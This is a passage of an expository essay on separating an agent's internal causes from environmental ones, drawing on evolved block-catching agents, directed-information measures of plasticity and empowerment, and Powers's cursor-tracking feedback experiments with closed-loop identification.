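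Lewontin makes an exception for outcomes that simply add their causes, as 2e + s does. The effect of fertiliser is then the same for every variety, and a study of one population can estimate it for others. The shares still vary, as the fall from 80% to 59% shows. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate statistical effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that crediting genes or environment makes no sense in a single case, but thinks one factor may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. He considers the analysis of variance a poor way to measure this and proposes an alternative in another paper.

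### Eight nodes and a falling block

In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues tried to divide single actions between internal and external causes, which Lewontin had thought impossible when causes interact. They used simulated agents small enough to analyse completely. In a world 35 units wide and 16 high, a block falls diagonally while an agent three units wide moves left or right along the bottom. The agent has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others.

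Each agent has up to eight nodes, which are either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. A sensor is on when the block is directly above it. The agent moves one way if only the first motor is on, the other way if only the second is on, and otherwise stands still. The agents are deterministic. Their motors reset before every step, so the motors have no direct effect on the hidden nodes.

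| Condition | Sensors | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

The sensors are at the agent's two ends, with a gap of one unit between them. A block of size 3 can cover both sensors at once and a block of size 1 can't, so a baseline agent can tell the two sizes apart from a single reading. An agent with one sensor has to combine readings from several steps. An agent with the hard task does too, because no single reading separates size 1 from size 2, or size 3 from size 4. All three conditions require some memory, because one reading doesn't show which way the block is moving.

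The agents' wiring evolved in simulation. In each condition, the researchers started 50 populations of 100 agents with random genomes, which encoded the nodes' connections and rules. Agents that handled more blocks correctly tended to leave more copies in the next generation, with random mutations. After 30,000 generations, 49 of the 50 baseline populations, 48 of the hard-task populations and 11 of the one-sensor populations had produced agents that succeeded at least 80% of the time. For the one-sensor condition, the main comparisons use only those 11 populations.

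### The cause of a single move

The definition of a cause in the experiment comes from *What caused what?* (2017), by Larissa Albantakis and three co-authors. To find the cause of a motor's state, one looks at every set of nodes that could have affected the motor and at the state each set was in one step earlier. A set is a candidate if the motor's state makes that earlier state more probable. If x is the earlier state of the set and y the state of the motor, the causal strength is

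α = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

and the actual cause is the set with the greatest strength. The calculation starts with every combination of node states equally likely, as though someone had set the nodes at random.

Suppose that a motor is on exactly when one sensor and one hidden node are both on, and that both are on now. The probability that both are on is ¼ at the outset and 1 given that the motor is on, so the pair has a strength of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For the sensor or the hidden node alone, the probability rises only from ½ to 1, which is 1 bit, so the pair is the cause.

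When the sensor is off and the hidden node is on, the motor is off. Given that the motor is off, the probability that the sensor is off rises from ½ to ⅔, which gives a causal strength of 0.415 bits. The probability that the hidden node is on falls from ½ to ⅓, so its being on isn't a cause. Adding the hidden node to the sensor leaves the strength at 0.415 bits, and the theory selects the smaller of two equally strong sets, so the sensor alone is the cause. The same wiring can therefore give a motor's state a joint cause at one moment and a purely external cause at another.

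The state of both motors together can have its own cause if it carries information that the motors don't carry separately. The researchers split the motors and the earlier nodes into matching groups, and compare the joint probability with the product of the separate ones:

α = min log₂ [ p(x | y) / ( p(x₁ | y₁) × p(x₂ | y₂) ) ]

The minimum is over all permitted ways of making the split, so α measures what even the least damaging split would lose.

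One agent moved right at tick 15, with its first motor off and its second on. A sensor and a hidden node, both on, caused the first motor's state with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden nodes, which were off, caused the second motor's state with a strength of 0.415 bits. These three nodes also caused the joint state of the motors, which added another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each strength equally among the nodes in the cause, so the hidden nodes contributed 1.26 of the 2.245 bits, or 56%. The agent's other sensor contributed nothing, although wires connected it to both motors. When the agent made the same move at tick 32, that sensor was part of the cause.

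### Direct causes and longer chains

In the one-sensor condition, the hidden nodes had more causal strength than in the other conditions, and the sensors had less. As the researchers had expected, agents that received less information from outside relied more on their internal states. In the hard task, the hidden nodes' share of causal strength was about the same as in the baseline condition. The total strength was lower, but the causes included more nodes. The researchers suggest that each move depended on a wider combination of circumstances because these agents had more kinds of block to classify with the same few moves.

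The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between the conditions, so a comparison of that wiring alone would have missed these results.

Juel and colleagues also traced causes further back. For each move after tick 15, they found the nodes that caused it, then the nodes that caused those nodes' states, and so on. They stopped after 15 steps, or earlier if only sensors were left. The chains lasted longer and were more complex in both difficult conditions than in the baseline. The sensors and the hidden nodes also both had greater total strength, but the hidden nodes' share was larger than in the baseline only in the one-sensor condition.

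The comparison uses only the 11 successful one-sensor populations. Including the other 39 changed every measure of the longer chains, so the figures reflect both how well an agent performs and how many sensors it has.

### How much depends on the definition

The researchers acknowledge that no single theory of causation is accepted and that other formal methods might also apply to their agents. Some of their numbers depend on details of the theory they chose and on the rule of dividing strength equally among nodes. When a sensor and a hidden node jointly turn on a motor, the rule gives each one of the two bits, regardless of how their roles differ.

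Suppose an engineer replaces the hidden node with two nodes that are always in the same state, and the motor comes on when the sensor and both new nodes are on. The agent behaves as before, but the cause now contains three nodes, its strength is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the hidden nodes' share has risen from 50% to 67%. This happens partly because the calculation gives equal weight to combinations in which the two nodes differ, although these never arise.

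A defender of the method could reply that the agent now has more parts working together inside it, and that a measure of internal causes ought to reflect this. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) addresses whether internal structure should count in this way by comparing proposed measures of autonomy. It uses evolved agents that solved the same navigation task with different wiring, so measures of the task and the input–output behaviour can be separated from measures of what is inside the agent. If the hidden share measures what is inside, it can't also show how far outside influences control behaviour, because the two versions of the engineer's agent respond identically to every input.

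The level of detail matters too. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) applies the same theory to an agent described both in terms of its smallest elements and in terms of larger units made up of them. The immediate causes at the finer level don't explain why two of the agent's outputs occurred together. So even people who accept the theory have to decide which parts to count before they can divide an action among them. (Measures of the information that flows between an agent and its environment avoid dividing single actions, though they raise other questions.)

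### The causes of internal causes

Even an undisputed internal cause has earlier causes. Every internal state of a deterministic agent is a function of its starting state and earlier inputs, so a hidden node that helps to move the agent may be on because of a sensor reading several ticks ago. How much this matters depends on how far back we trace the causes. Suppose a lamp with a latch came on when its button was first pressed, 1,000 ticks ago. A 15-step trace finds only the latch keeping itself on, while a 1,000-step trace reaches the press. If a lamp alternates between light and dark and ignores its button, even the longest trace leads back only to the starting state.

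It is also unclear whether a cause of an event's cause is always a cause of the event itself. In a standard philosophical example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused him to survive. Juel and colleagues leave this question open, although their longer causal chains consist of causes of causes.

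An agent's design has causes as well. The one-sensor agents relied more on their hidden nodes because of the conditions in which they evolved, so one might attribute those internal causes to the environment. Skinner came to hold a similar view. *Selection by consequences*, his essay from the 1980s, describes human behaviour as the joint product of natural selection, the rewards in a person's own life, and the culture that others maintain. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 7* (2020), he wrote that the idea that the environment initiates each response was long out of date. He proposed instead: "The environment selects behavior." In another passage, on the Foundation's page for chapter 4, he says people resist this account because it has no place for a person as an initiating agent.

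All 50 one-sensor populations faced the same blocks under the same rules for 30,000 generations, but only 11 reached 80% success. Selection had different variants to act on in each population because the starting genomes and mutations were random, so the task conditions alone don't explain which wiring evolved.

The same regress applies to the environment. If we can't attribute the ant's path to the ant because earlier events shaped the ant, we can't attribute it to the beach either, because wind and waves shaped the beach. Some of the earlier events may also be the agent's own actions. In the block-catching task, Juel and colleagues treat a cause as external when the chain of causes reaches a sensor, but that sensor may be on only because the agent moved under the block a tick earlier.

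## A mouse among light switches: influence measured in both directions

When an agent and its environment influence each other in this way, information theory can measure the influence in each direction separately, in bits. This doesn't require working out how much of a single action is due to each cause, or comparing shares of variance.

In their 2025 paper on plasticity, Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in the room it occupies. When it pulls the lever in room k, the light changes with probability k/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether it changes. A coin toss also decides when the mouse leaves the lever alone. The lever therefore has no effect in room 0 and always changes the light in room n, but even there the mouse can't prevent a change.

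A small change to the setup gives the mouse complete control of the light in the last room. Each lever now has two positions, on and off. At each tick, the mouse sees the light and then sets the lever. At the next tick, the light matches the lever with probability k/n, and otherwise is set by a fair coin flip.

### Bits in each direction

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is:

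H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information between X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the same in both directions. If the lever and the light always match, and their two settings are equally likely, they share one bit whether the mouse copies the light or the light follows the lever.

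Directed information uses the order of events to separate these cases. From observations to actions, it is

I(O → A) = Σₜ I(O₁, …, Oₜ ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Each term concerns one action. Imagine an onlooker who knows all the agent's earlier actions and tries to predict the next one, first without the observations and then with them. The term is the amount by which the observations reduce the onlooker's uncertainty. From actions to observations, the formula is

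I(A → O) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁ ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

Suppose a mouse in room 0 always sets the lever to match the light, which a fair coin flip determines at each tick. An onlooker who can't see the light has one bit of uncertainty about each lever setting, and one who can see it has none, so I(O → A) is 3 bits over three ticks. The lever's past settings don't help predict the light, so I(A → O) is 0.

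Suppose a mouse in the last room sets the lever by tossing a fair coin. The light starts dark and then shows each lever setting one tick later. Over three ticks, the first observation is always dark and the next two repeat the first two actions, so I(A → O) is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 bits. I(O → A) is 0 because the mouse ignores the light.

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s on two-way communication. James Massey gave it its present form in 1990. Marko applied his theory to the social behaviour of two monkeys. In a pattern he called dictator behaviour, one monkey's actions were harder to predict than the other's, and more information went from that monkey to the other than came back.

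### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity in a particular environment as I(O → A), which measures how much its observations influence its actions. Its empowerment is I(A → O), which measures how much its actions influence its observations. They extend both measures to arbitrary windows of time, so one can measure how observations in the first hour affect actions in the second. Their formula treats events before the window as known, because an earlier event that affected both observations and actions could otherwise look like influence within the window.

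An agent that follows a fixed list of actions has no plasticity. Neither does one whose behaviour depends only on the time or its own past actions, such as a lamp that alternates between light and dark whatever happens to its button.

We can calculate both quantities in a corridor of five rooms for the mouse that copies the light and the mouse that sets the lever at random. The light in room k matches the lever's last setting with probability (1 + k/4)/2, because the coin agrees with the lever half the time. The figures are in bits per tick and apply after the first tick.

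| Room | Chance that the light matches the lever | Empowerment of the random mouse | Plasticity of the copying mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

In room 2, someone who knows the last lever setting still has H(0.75) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the light. The random mouse's action has therefore removed 0.19 of the original bit. If the copying mouse is in the room instead, the remaining 0.81 bits pass from the light to its next lever setting. The random mouse has no plasticity in any room, and the copying mouse has no empowerment. (With the lever in the original example, even the best mixture of pulling and not pulling would give the mouse only log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits, of empowerment per tick in the last room.)

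Swapping the interface's two sets, actions and observations, turns an agent into an environment. An agent's plasticity therefore always equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This follows directly from the definitions, since I(O → A) is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, whose actions are each other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. If Bob wins more chips, he can choose among more bets, which raises the limit on his empowerment and Alice's plasticity. A single choice can convey at most 1 bit when there are two possible bets and 3 bits when there are eight.

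The two directions add up to the mutual information between the whole sequences:

I(O₁, …, Oₙ ; A₁, …, Aₙ) = I(O → A) + I(A → O)

This is the conservation law of directed information. It limits how much plasticity and empowerment an agent can have over the same ticks, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. If the window contains m observations and m′ actions, then

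plasticity + empowerment ≤ min{ m log₂|O|, m′ log₂|A| }

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. (The published formula uses b − a for the number of ticks from a to b, which is one too few. For a single tick it would give a limit of zero, although the copying mouse has one bit of plasticity in room 0.)

With one light and a two-position lever, plasticity and empowerment can add up to at most 20 bits over 20 ticks. Suppose a mouse copies the light in room 0 for ten ticks. Someone then carries it to room 4, where the light starts dark, and it sets the lever at random for another ten. Its plasticity is 10 bits. Its empowerment is 9 bits rather than 10 because no observation follows the last action. An agent can have a lot of both by alternating like this, but it can't have the maximum of both in the same ticks.

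### Why a deterministic environment gives zero

The copying mouse is deterministic and has the greatest possible plasticity in room 0, so an agent doesn't need randomness of its own to be plastic. But the same mouse has no plasticity in room 4, where the lever always determines the light. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has zero plasticity in every deterministic environment.

Anyone who knows a deterministic agent's function can work out its past actions from its observations. Similarly, anyone who knows a deterministic environment's function can work out every observation up to tick t from the actions before t. Each term of I(O → A) measures what the observations add for someone who already knows those actions. In a deterministic environment they add nothing, so every term is zero.

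By the same argument with the roles exchanged, a deterministic agent has no empowerment in any environment. The lamp, for example, has zero empowerment in this sense, even if people leave the room whenever it goes dark. If both agent and environment are deterministic, the whole history is certain in advance and all the measures are zero.

Lucas and Precup (2026) show the same pattern in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, which presents a method for finding highly plastic behaviour. They prove that a deterministic policy can always maximise their objective, which is related but not identical to directed information. In an environment with two states and two actions, their method produced a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment, while the policy with the most empowerment chose actions at random in both states.

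In a larger simulation, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where every move led to a random square, or to another where it could move freely. The agent that maximised plasticity went to the random room. Its choice of move made no difference there, but its position was unpredictable at every step, so it always had something new to respond to. High plasticity therefore doesn't mean that an agent is learning anything useful.

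An older definition of empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its later sensor readings if it could choose those actions with any probabilities. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent in a maze can move in four directions or stay put, and senses its location. From an open square it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can reach only two, which gives 1 bit. A deterministic agent in the open square also has 2.32 bits, because the definition counts all five squares it could reach.

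### Two replies to the zero result

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that zero plasticity in deterministic environments may look puzzling. They reply mainly that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. An experimenter has to change the environment from outside to find out how the agent would respond. They therefore also define plasticity relative to a set of environments that interventions might produce. This plasticity is the highest directed information in any of them, so adding environments to the set can never lower it.

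But interventions alone don't solve the problem. If every environment in the set is deterministic, plasticity is zero in each, so the maximum is zero too. Suppose the set contains a light that is always on and a light that is always off. The copying mouse sets the lever differently for the two lights, but its plasticity is zero with each and so zero relative to the set. If the experimenter instead tosses a fair coin to decide which light to install, the mouse faces a single environment that is random at the first tick, and its plasticity is one bit. In the machine-learning studies that Abel and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly changed a network's inputs or labels at random, which supplies the missing uncertainty.

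The other reply is to measure the influence of observations on something inside the agent, such as its memory. An agent that can remember only five observations has forgotten some of them by tick seven, so a deterministic environment may look random to it. Suppose a light repeatedly stays on for six ticks and then off for six. An onlooker with the full record can predict it exactly, but a mouse that remembers only the last five ticks can't tell, when all five were lit, whether the light has been on for five ticks or six. For all the mouse knows, the light is as likely to go off next as to stay on.

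Abel and colleagues sketch a formula for this purpose, I(O → S), where S is the sequence of the agent's internal states. It can be positive in a deterministic environment. In room 4, a mouse might set the lever at random and remember only whether the light is on now. Its plasticity is zero, but one bit per tick passes from the light to its memory, because its last lever setting can't be inferred from its earlier memories. If the mouse is also deterministic, its internal states are certain in advance, so I(O → S) is zero too. The mouse with the six-tick light is uncertain because of what it has forgotten, and the formula doesn't represent this uncertainty. A measure that did would need a probability for each point the light might have reached in its cycle.

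### Information or causal influence

After the copying mouse has spent some time in room 4, the light and the lever keep repeating each other, and the mouse's plasticity is zero. Yet if an experimenter switches the light by hand, the mouse immediately moves the lever, so the light has been affecting its behaviour all along. Observations can therefore causally influence actions even when plasticity is zero. In a deterministic environment, zero plasticity shows only that an onlooker could have worked out everything in the observations from the agent's earlier actions.

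A positive value is better evidence of causation, provided agent and environment affect each other only through the interface. In that case, if knowing the observations helps to predict an action, the agent function must give different probabilities after different observations. Otherwise, a hidden common cause could also produce a positive value. For example, a passing lorry might shake a loose bulb and, a tick later, startle the mouse into moving the lever. Directed information from the light to the lever would then be positive even if the mouse were blind.

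Tsur and colleagues give an exact expression for the difference between observing and intervening when there are no hidden causes. Suppose the random mouse is in room 4. Anyone who sees the light go on, off and on can infer the last three lever settings. If an experimenter had produced the same sequence by hand, no one could infer anything about the lever from the lights, because the mouse would still be tossing its coin. The average discrepancy between the probabilities of the lever settings in the two cases is I(A → O), the information in the observations that is due to the agent's earlier actions. In this example it is one bit per tick.

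Directed information can also attribute to one source an influence that depends on two. Suppose someone flips a fair coin at each tick to decide whether to press the button that toggles a lamp. The lamp has one bit of plasticity per tick, since its previous state and the coin-driven choice together determine whether it is on. After the first tick, though, knowing only whether the button was just pressed doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, because a press turns it on only if it was off, so the bit depends on the combination of the two. *Information Flows?* (2015) raises a similar objection to transfer entropy, a version of directed information with limited memory, and argues that it doesn't measure a flow from one place to another.

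Several researchers have concluded that a causal measure has to refer to interventions explicitly. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) distinguishes information transfer from causal effect on this ground, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) contrasts directed information with information flow, a measure by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that information flow is the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause at random, using the probabilities it would have without the intervention. Salge and colleagues instead let the experimenter choose the probabilities that convey the most information, which gives the capacity of the channel.

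These measures give different values in simple cases. The table shows the long-run bits per tick from the light to the mouse's next lever setting.

| Situation | Plasticity | Information flow | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light follows a fair coin, and the mouse copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The light is always on, and the mouse copies it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The light repeats the last lever setting, and the mouse matches the light nine times in ten | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

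In the last row, the light is on half the time in the long run. If an experimenter sets it with a fair coin, the mouse's response conveys 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits. Plasticity doesn't capture this influence because an onlooker who knows the last lever setting already knows whether the light is on. In the middle row, even information flow is zero, because the experimenter sets the light with its usual probabilities, which means it is always on. Only capacity reflects that the mouse would respond if the light went off.

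Plasticity therefore measures how much information passes in a particular interaction, while capacity comes closer to measuring how much causal influence observations could have. A mouse that ignores the light has a capacity of zero in the same room, so neither measure shows that the environment matters more than the agent's structure.

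## A person steering a cursor: how feedback hides the agent's own function

When an agent acts to keep its own inputs steady, the relation between outside events and its actions can be almost perfectly regular and still reveal very little about the agent. William Powers demonstrated this with people steering a spot of light in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). He wanted psychologists to adopt the engineering theory of feedback control, and he thought ignoring feedback had led them to misread many of their results.

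### A handle, a cursor and an unseen push

In Powers's basic experiment, a practised subject sits at a screen and holds a stick that pivots near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moves up and down over a fixed grid of dots, and the subject has to keep it level with the centre row. Sixty times a second, the computer adds the stick's position to a disturbance and places the cursor at the total. The disturbance is a random signal, smoothed so that it drifts slowly, with little variation faster than one cycle in five seconds. The subject can sense it only through the cursor. Each run lasts a minute and has a different disturbance. Powers first used regular waves, but stopped after a critic suggested that people were memorising them.

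The handle's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance, and the cursor strayed from its place by only about 2% of full scale. Ignoring signs, the correlation between disturbance and handle was normally above 0.99, where 1 would mean exact proportion. The correlation of the cursor with either the handle or the disturbance was normally below 0.1. The handle's movements could therefore be predicted almost perfectly from the disturbance, which the subject couldn't see, but hardly at all from the cursor, which the subject could see. According to *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, an online demonstration by the psychologist Richard Marken, the correlation between cursor and mouse is also nearly zero when people do a similar task with a computer mouse.

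A few lines of algebra explain the mirror image. Let c be the cursor's distance from the target, h the position of the handle (not a history, in this section) and d the disturbance. The environment's rule is c = h + d. Suppose the person's rule is h = −kc, where k measures how strongly the person reacts to an error. Substituting one rule into the other gives

c = d/(1 + k)  and  h = −kd/(1 + k)

If k is 50, the handle cancels 50/51 of the disturbance, or 98%. A disturbance that would push the cursor 51 millimetres up leaves it 1 millimetre above the target, because the handle moves it down 50. Powers estimated that k was at least 30 for most practised subjects and possibly much larger.

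These formulas describe only where the loop settles. If the person read the cursor once per tick and moved the handle straight to −50c, a constant disturbance of 1 would send the handle to −50, then to 2,450, and farther with each tick. Powers showed that the loop settles if the handle moves only a fraction K of the way to its computed position at each tick. With k = 50, K must be below 2/51, or about 4%. The handle's position then depends on the cursor's latest position and many earlier ones.

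### How a cause can have no correlation with its effect

If h = −kc held exactly at every moment, the correlation between cursor and handle would be −1. Powers measured a correlation close to 0, so the rule can't be right from moment to moment. He noted that his data suggested a different rule, in which the handle's position depends on the sum of past errors. Under that rule, the cursor's distance from the target determines how fast the handle moves, rather than where it is.

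Under this rule, the correlation approaches zero as the run gets longer, even if the person is deterministic. If the handle's speed is −rc, with r constant, the average of h × c is proportional to the average of h times its own rate of change. That product is half the rate of change of h². Because h² stays bounded, its average rate of change approaches zero.

Since d = c − h, and c and h are uncorrelated, the variance of the disturbance is the sum of the cursor's and handle's variances. If the cursor's standard deviation is a tenth of the disturbance's, the correlation between cursor and disturbance is 0.1, and the correlation between handle and disturbance is −√(1 − 0.01), or about −0.995. These values are close to those Powers reported.

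He concluded that the basis of experimental psychology fails in such a system, because a researcher using a standard analysis would dismiss the cursor as contributing nothing to behaviour. This is true of analyses that compare each action with the observation at the same moment. But under the accumulating rule, the cursor's history completely determines the handle's position, so the person's behaviour can be a function of input history even when the correlation is near zero.

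*Stimulus-Response vs. Control* proposes a stricter test, in which the same disturbance runs twice and the person makes nearly the same mouse movements both times. It argues that if some aspect of the cursor's movement caused the mouse movements, the cursor should also have moved the same way in both runs. This reverses the requirement on a function, which must give the same output for the same input but can also give the same output for different inputs, as a lamp is dark after two presses and after four.

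The mouse movements also aren't quite identical. Since c = h + d and the disturbance is the same in both runs, the two cursor positions differ by exactly as much as the two mouse positions. Suppose the disturbance is 51 at some moment, and the mouse is at −50 in the first run and −49 in the second. The mouse positions look the same, but the cursor is 1 unit from the target in the first run and 2 units in the second.

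### The behavioural illusion

To see what the relation between disturbance and handle reveals, let b be the handle's effect on the cursor, so that c = bh + d. With the settled rule h = −kc, the handle's response is

h = −kd/(1 + bk)

| Person's sensitivity k | Handle's effect b | Handle movement per unit of disturbance | Error left in the cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −0.980 | 0.0196 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.0099 |
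| 50 | 2 | −0.495 | 0.0099 |

Replacing the person with one who is twice as sensitive changes the response by 1%. Doubling the handle's effect roughly halves the response. When bk is large, the response is close to −d/b, which doesn't contain k. Powers calls this the behavioural illusion. An experimenter varies a stimulus, finds a regular response, and mistakes its form for a property of the organism when it is a property of the environment.

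Powers tested this by making the cursor's position a nonlinear function of the handle's. A small handle movement shifted the cursor three times as far at the edges of the screen as near the centre. Moving the handle halfway to its limit moved the cursor only a quarter as far as moving it all the way, so cancelling a quarter of the largest disturbance took half of the handle's range. The subjects' movements followed the exact inverse of this function, and most subjects noticed nothing unusual. Someone who plotted handle position against disturbance might have concluded that human responses follow a nonlinear law, although the nonlinearity came from Powers's program.

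In a more extreme version, the handle worked backwards near the centre. Some subjects complained that it was broken, but they learned to jump across the region where it made errors worse. Elsewhere they followed the predicted curve. A simulated person gave the same results whether its own rule was linear or not.

Powers applied the same reasoning to a rat that presses a lever for food, the kind of experiment Skinner's psychology relied on. Suppose the rat keeps its supply at one pellet a minute. If a pellet takes 10 presses, it presses 10 times a minute, and if the requirement rises to 20, it presses 20 times. If the experimenter gives it half a pellet a minute without any pressing, it has to earn only the other half, so it presses half as often. Powers says these predictions agree with well-known observations. The calculation works only because the rat maintains a level of supply that the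 schedule didn't set, even though the schedule appears to control the rat.

The environment determines the form of the response only if the agent is of the right kind. With k = 0, the handle never moves. With k = 1 and b = 1, its movement cancels half of the disturbance. Doubling k then raises the response to two thirds of the disturbance, while doubling b lowers it to one third, a change of the same size. Powers argues that high gains are normal, because organisms are sensitive to small changes and their actions strongly affect what they sense. That is a plausible generalisation from a few examples, and he had asked the people in his own experiments to control something.

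The experiments also show that the person chooses the target. When Powers asked subjects to hold the cursor at some other height, they did so equally well. When he asked them to move it in a slow rhythm, the cursor kept the rhythm while the handle moved irregularly. When one handle moved four cursors, each with its own disturbance, subjects could steady whichever cursor they picked. An observer can tell which one it is because its position varies much less than it would if the handle and its disturbance were unrelated. Subjects lose control if that cursor is covered with cardboard, but not if the others are.

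### Recovering the wrong function

An observer who wants k might think of ignoring the disturbance and comparing the handle with the cursor directly. In a noiseless loop with h = −kc, a single pair of readings would be enough. But hands tremble and attention wanders, so suppose that

h = −kc + n

where n is random noise that is independent of d. With b = 1, solving the two equations again gives

c = (d + n)/(1 + k)  and  h = (n − kd)/(1 + k)

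A regression finds the straight line that best predicts h from c. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of c. Writing σ² for a variance, this is

slope = (σₙ² − kσ_d²) / (σₙ² + σ_d²)

If noise and disturbance have the same variance and k is 50, the slope is (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5, so the person seems about half as sensitive as they really are. If the noise has 50 times the variance of the disturbance, the slope is 0. With no disturbance, it is +1, and the person seems to push the cursor away from the target.

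The regression gives a biased slope because the noise reaches the cursor through the handle. A tremor that lifts the hand also lifts the cursor, so the cursor's position is partly an effect of the action it is supposed to explain. The estimated slope is an average of the person's −k and the environment's +1, weighted by the variances of the disturbance and the noise, respectively. With no disturbance, c = h, so the slope reflects only the environment's relation. More readings make the estimate more precise but do not move it closer to −50.

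Engineers met this problem in factories, where they often have to study a process without switching off its controller. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) describes a simple loop in which correlation methods, applied directly, give the inverse of the feedback instead of the process being studied. In the tracking task, the person is the process and the handle's connection to the cursor is the feedback. If the handle had twice the effect on the cursor, the slope without a disturbance would be +½.

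Using the order of events doesn't always help. In another of their examples, the process has memory and the feedback is a fixed multiple of its output, so many different models fit the record equally well. In the tracking task, suppose the handle's next position is p times its present position, minus q times the cursor's, plus noise. With no disturbance, the cursor's position c is b times the handle's position h, so the handle's next position is (p − bq)h plus noise, and only p − bq can be estimated from the record. If that is 0.5 with b = 1, the person might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, or might have p = 0.5 and q = 0 and be ignoring the cursor. Distinguishing the two would require histories in which c differs from bh, and these never occur without a disturbance.

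Gustavsson and colleagues point out that switching between two feedback settings solves this problem, but knowing the feedback does not. If the experimenter doubles b, the first person's figure falls to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, while the second person's stays at 0.5.

### An independent push as the remedy

The experimenter can also use the disturbance. Because d is independent of the noise, the part of the cursor's movement that goes with d isn't contaminated by the trembling of the hand. The covariances with d are

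cov(h, d) = −kσ_d²/(1 + k)  and  cov(c, d) = σ_d²/(1 + k)

Dividing the first covariance by the second gives −k, however large the noise is. With k = 50 and a disturbance of variance 1, the covariances are −0.980 and 0.0196, and their ratio is −50.

Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives the classic engineering version of this ratio, comparing input and output with an external signal separately at each frequency. Forssell and Ljung brought the common methods for closed loops into one framework in *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999). Enqvist divides the methods into three groups. Joint methods, like the ratio above, treat both the input and the output as responses to the external signal. Indirect methods estimate how the whole loop responds to that signal, then use knowledge of the feedback to work out the process itself. Direct methods use only the input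 and output, as the failed regression did, but include a model of the noise. These direct methods give the right answer if the model can describe both the true process and the true noise, and the data are varied enough. Ljung and Forssell, in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (1999), trace the bias of direct methods to the correlation between input and noise, and show how to set up the noise model to avoid it.

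The ratio gives the person's sensitivity to the cursor only if the experimenter records the disturbance and the person can sense it only through the cursor. Suppose the person could also see d and moved the handle to cancel half of it directly, so that h = −50c − 0.5d. The ratio would be −50.5/0.5 = −101, about twice the true sensitivity of −50.

Even when the conditions hold, good control makes the estimate imprecise. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, confirm a known result that accuracy is poor at the frequencies where the controller works well. The indirect method in effect divides the handle's movement by the disturbance left in the cursor. A better controller leaves less of the disturbance, so a small measurement error changes the estimate of k more. If the handle moves −0.98 units per unit of disturbance, then k = 0.98/0.02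 = 49, but a measurement of −0.97 would give 32 and one of −0.99 would give 99.

The ratio has the same weakness, because it divides by the small covariance between cursor and disturbance. When noise and disturbance have equal variances, its typical error is about 51/√N for N independent readings. One of Powers's runs lasted 60 seconds with a disturbance limited to about 0.2 cycles a second, which gives roughly 24 independent readings and an error of about 10. With 10,000 readings, the error would fall to about 0.5, while the ordinary regression would still return −24.5.

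Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* that feedback biases standard methods even when the model is as flexible as a neural network. They use an indirect method, adding an external signal and building a copy of the known controller into the model. In their experiments, this method outperformed direct ones when the external signal was weak or when feedback had correlated the noise with the input.

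### The speed of a moving hand

Powers derived the behavioural illusion for an agent that cancels disturbances. Researchers disagree about whether it also explains one of the best-known regularities in human movement, which is that people slow down at sharp bends when they draw a curve. *Comments on Marken and Shaffer* (2018) states the law in the form

V ≈ C × R^β

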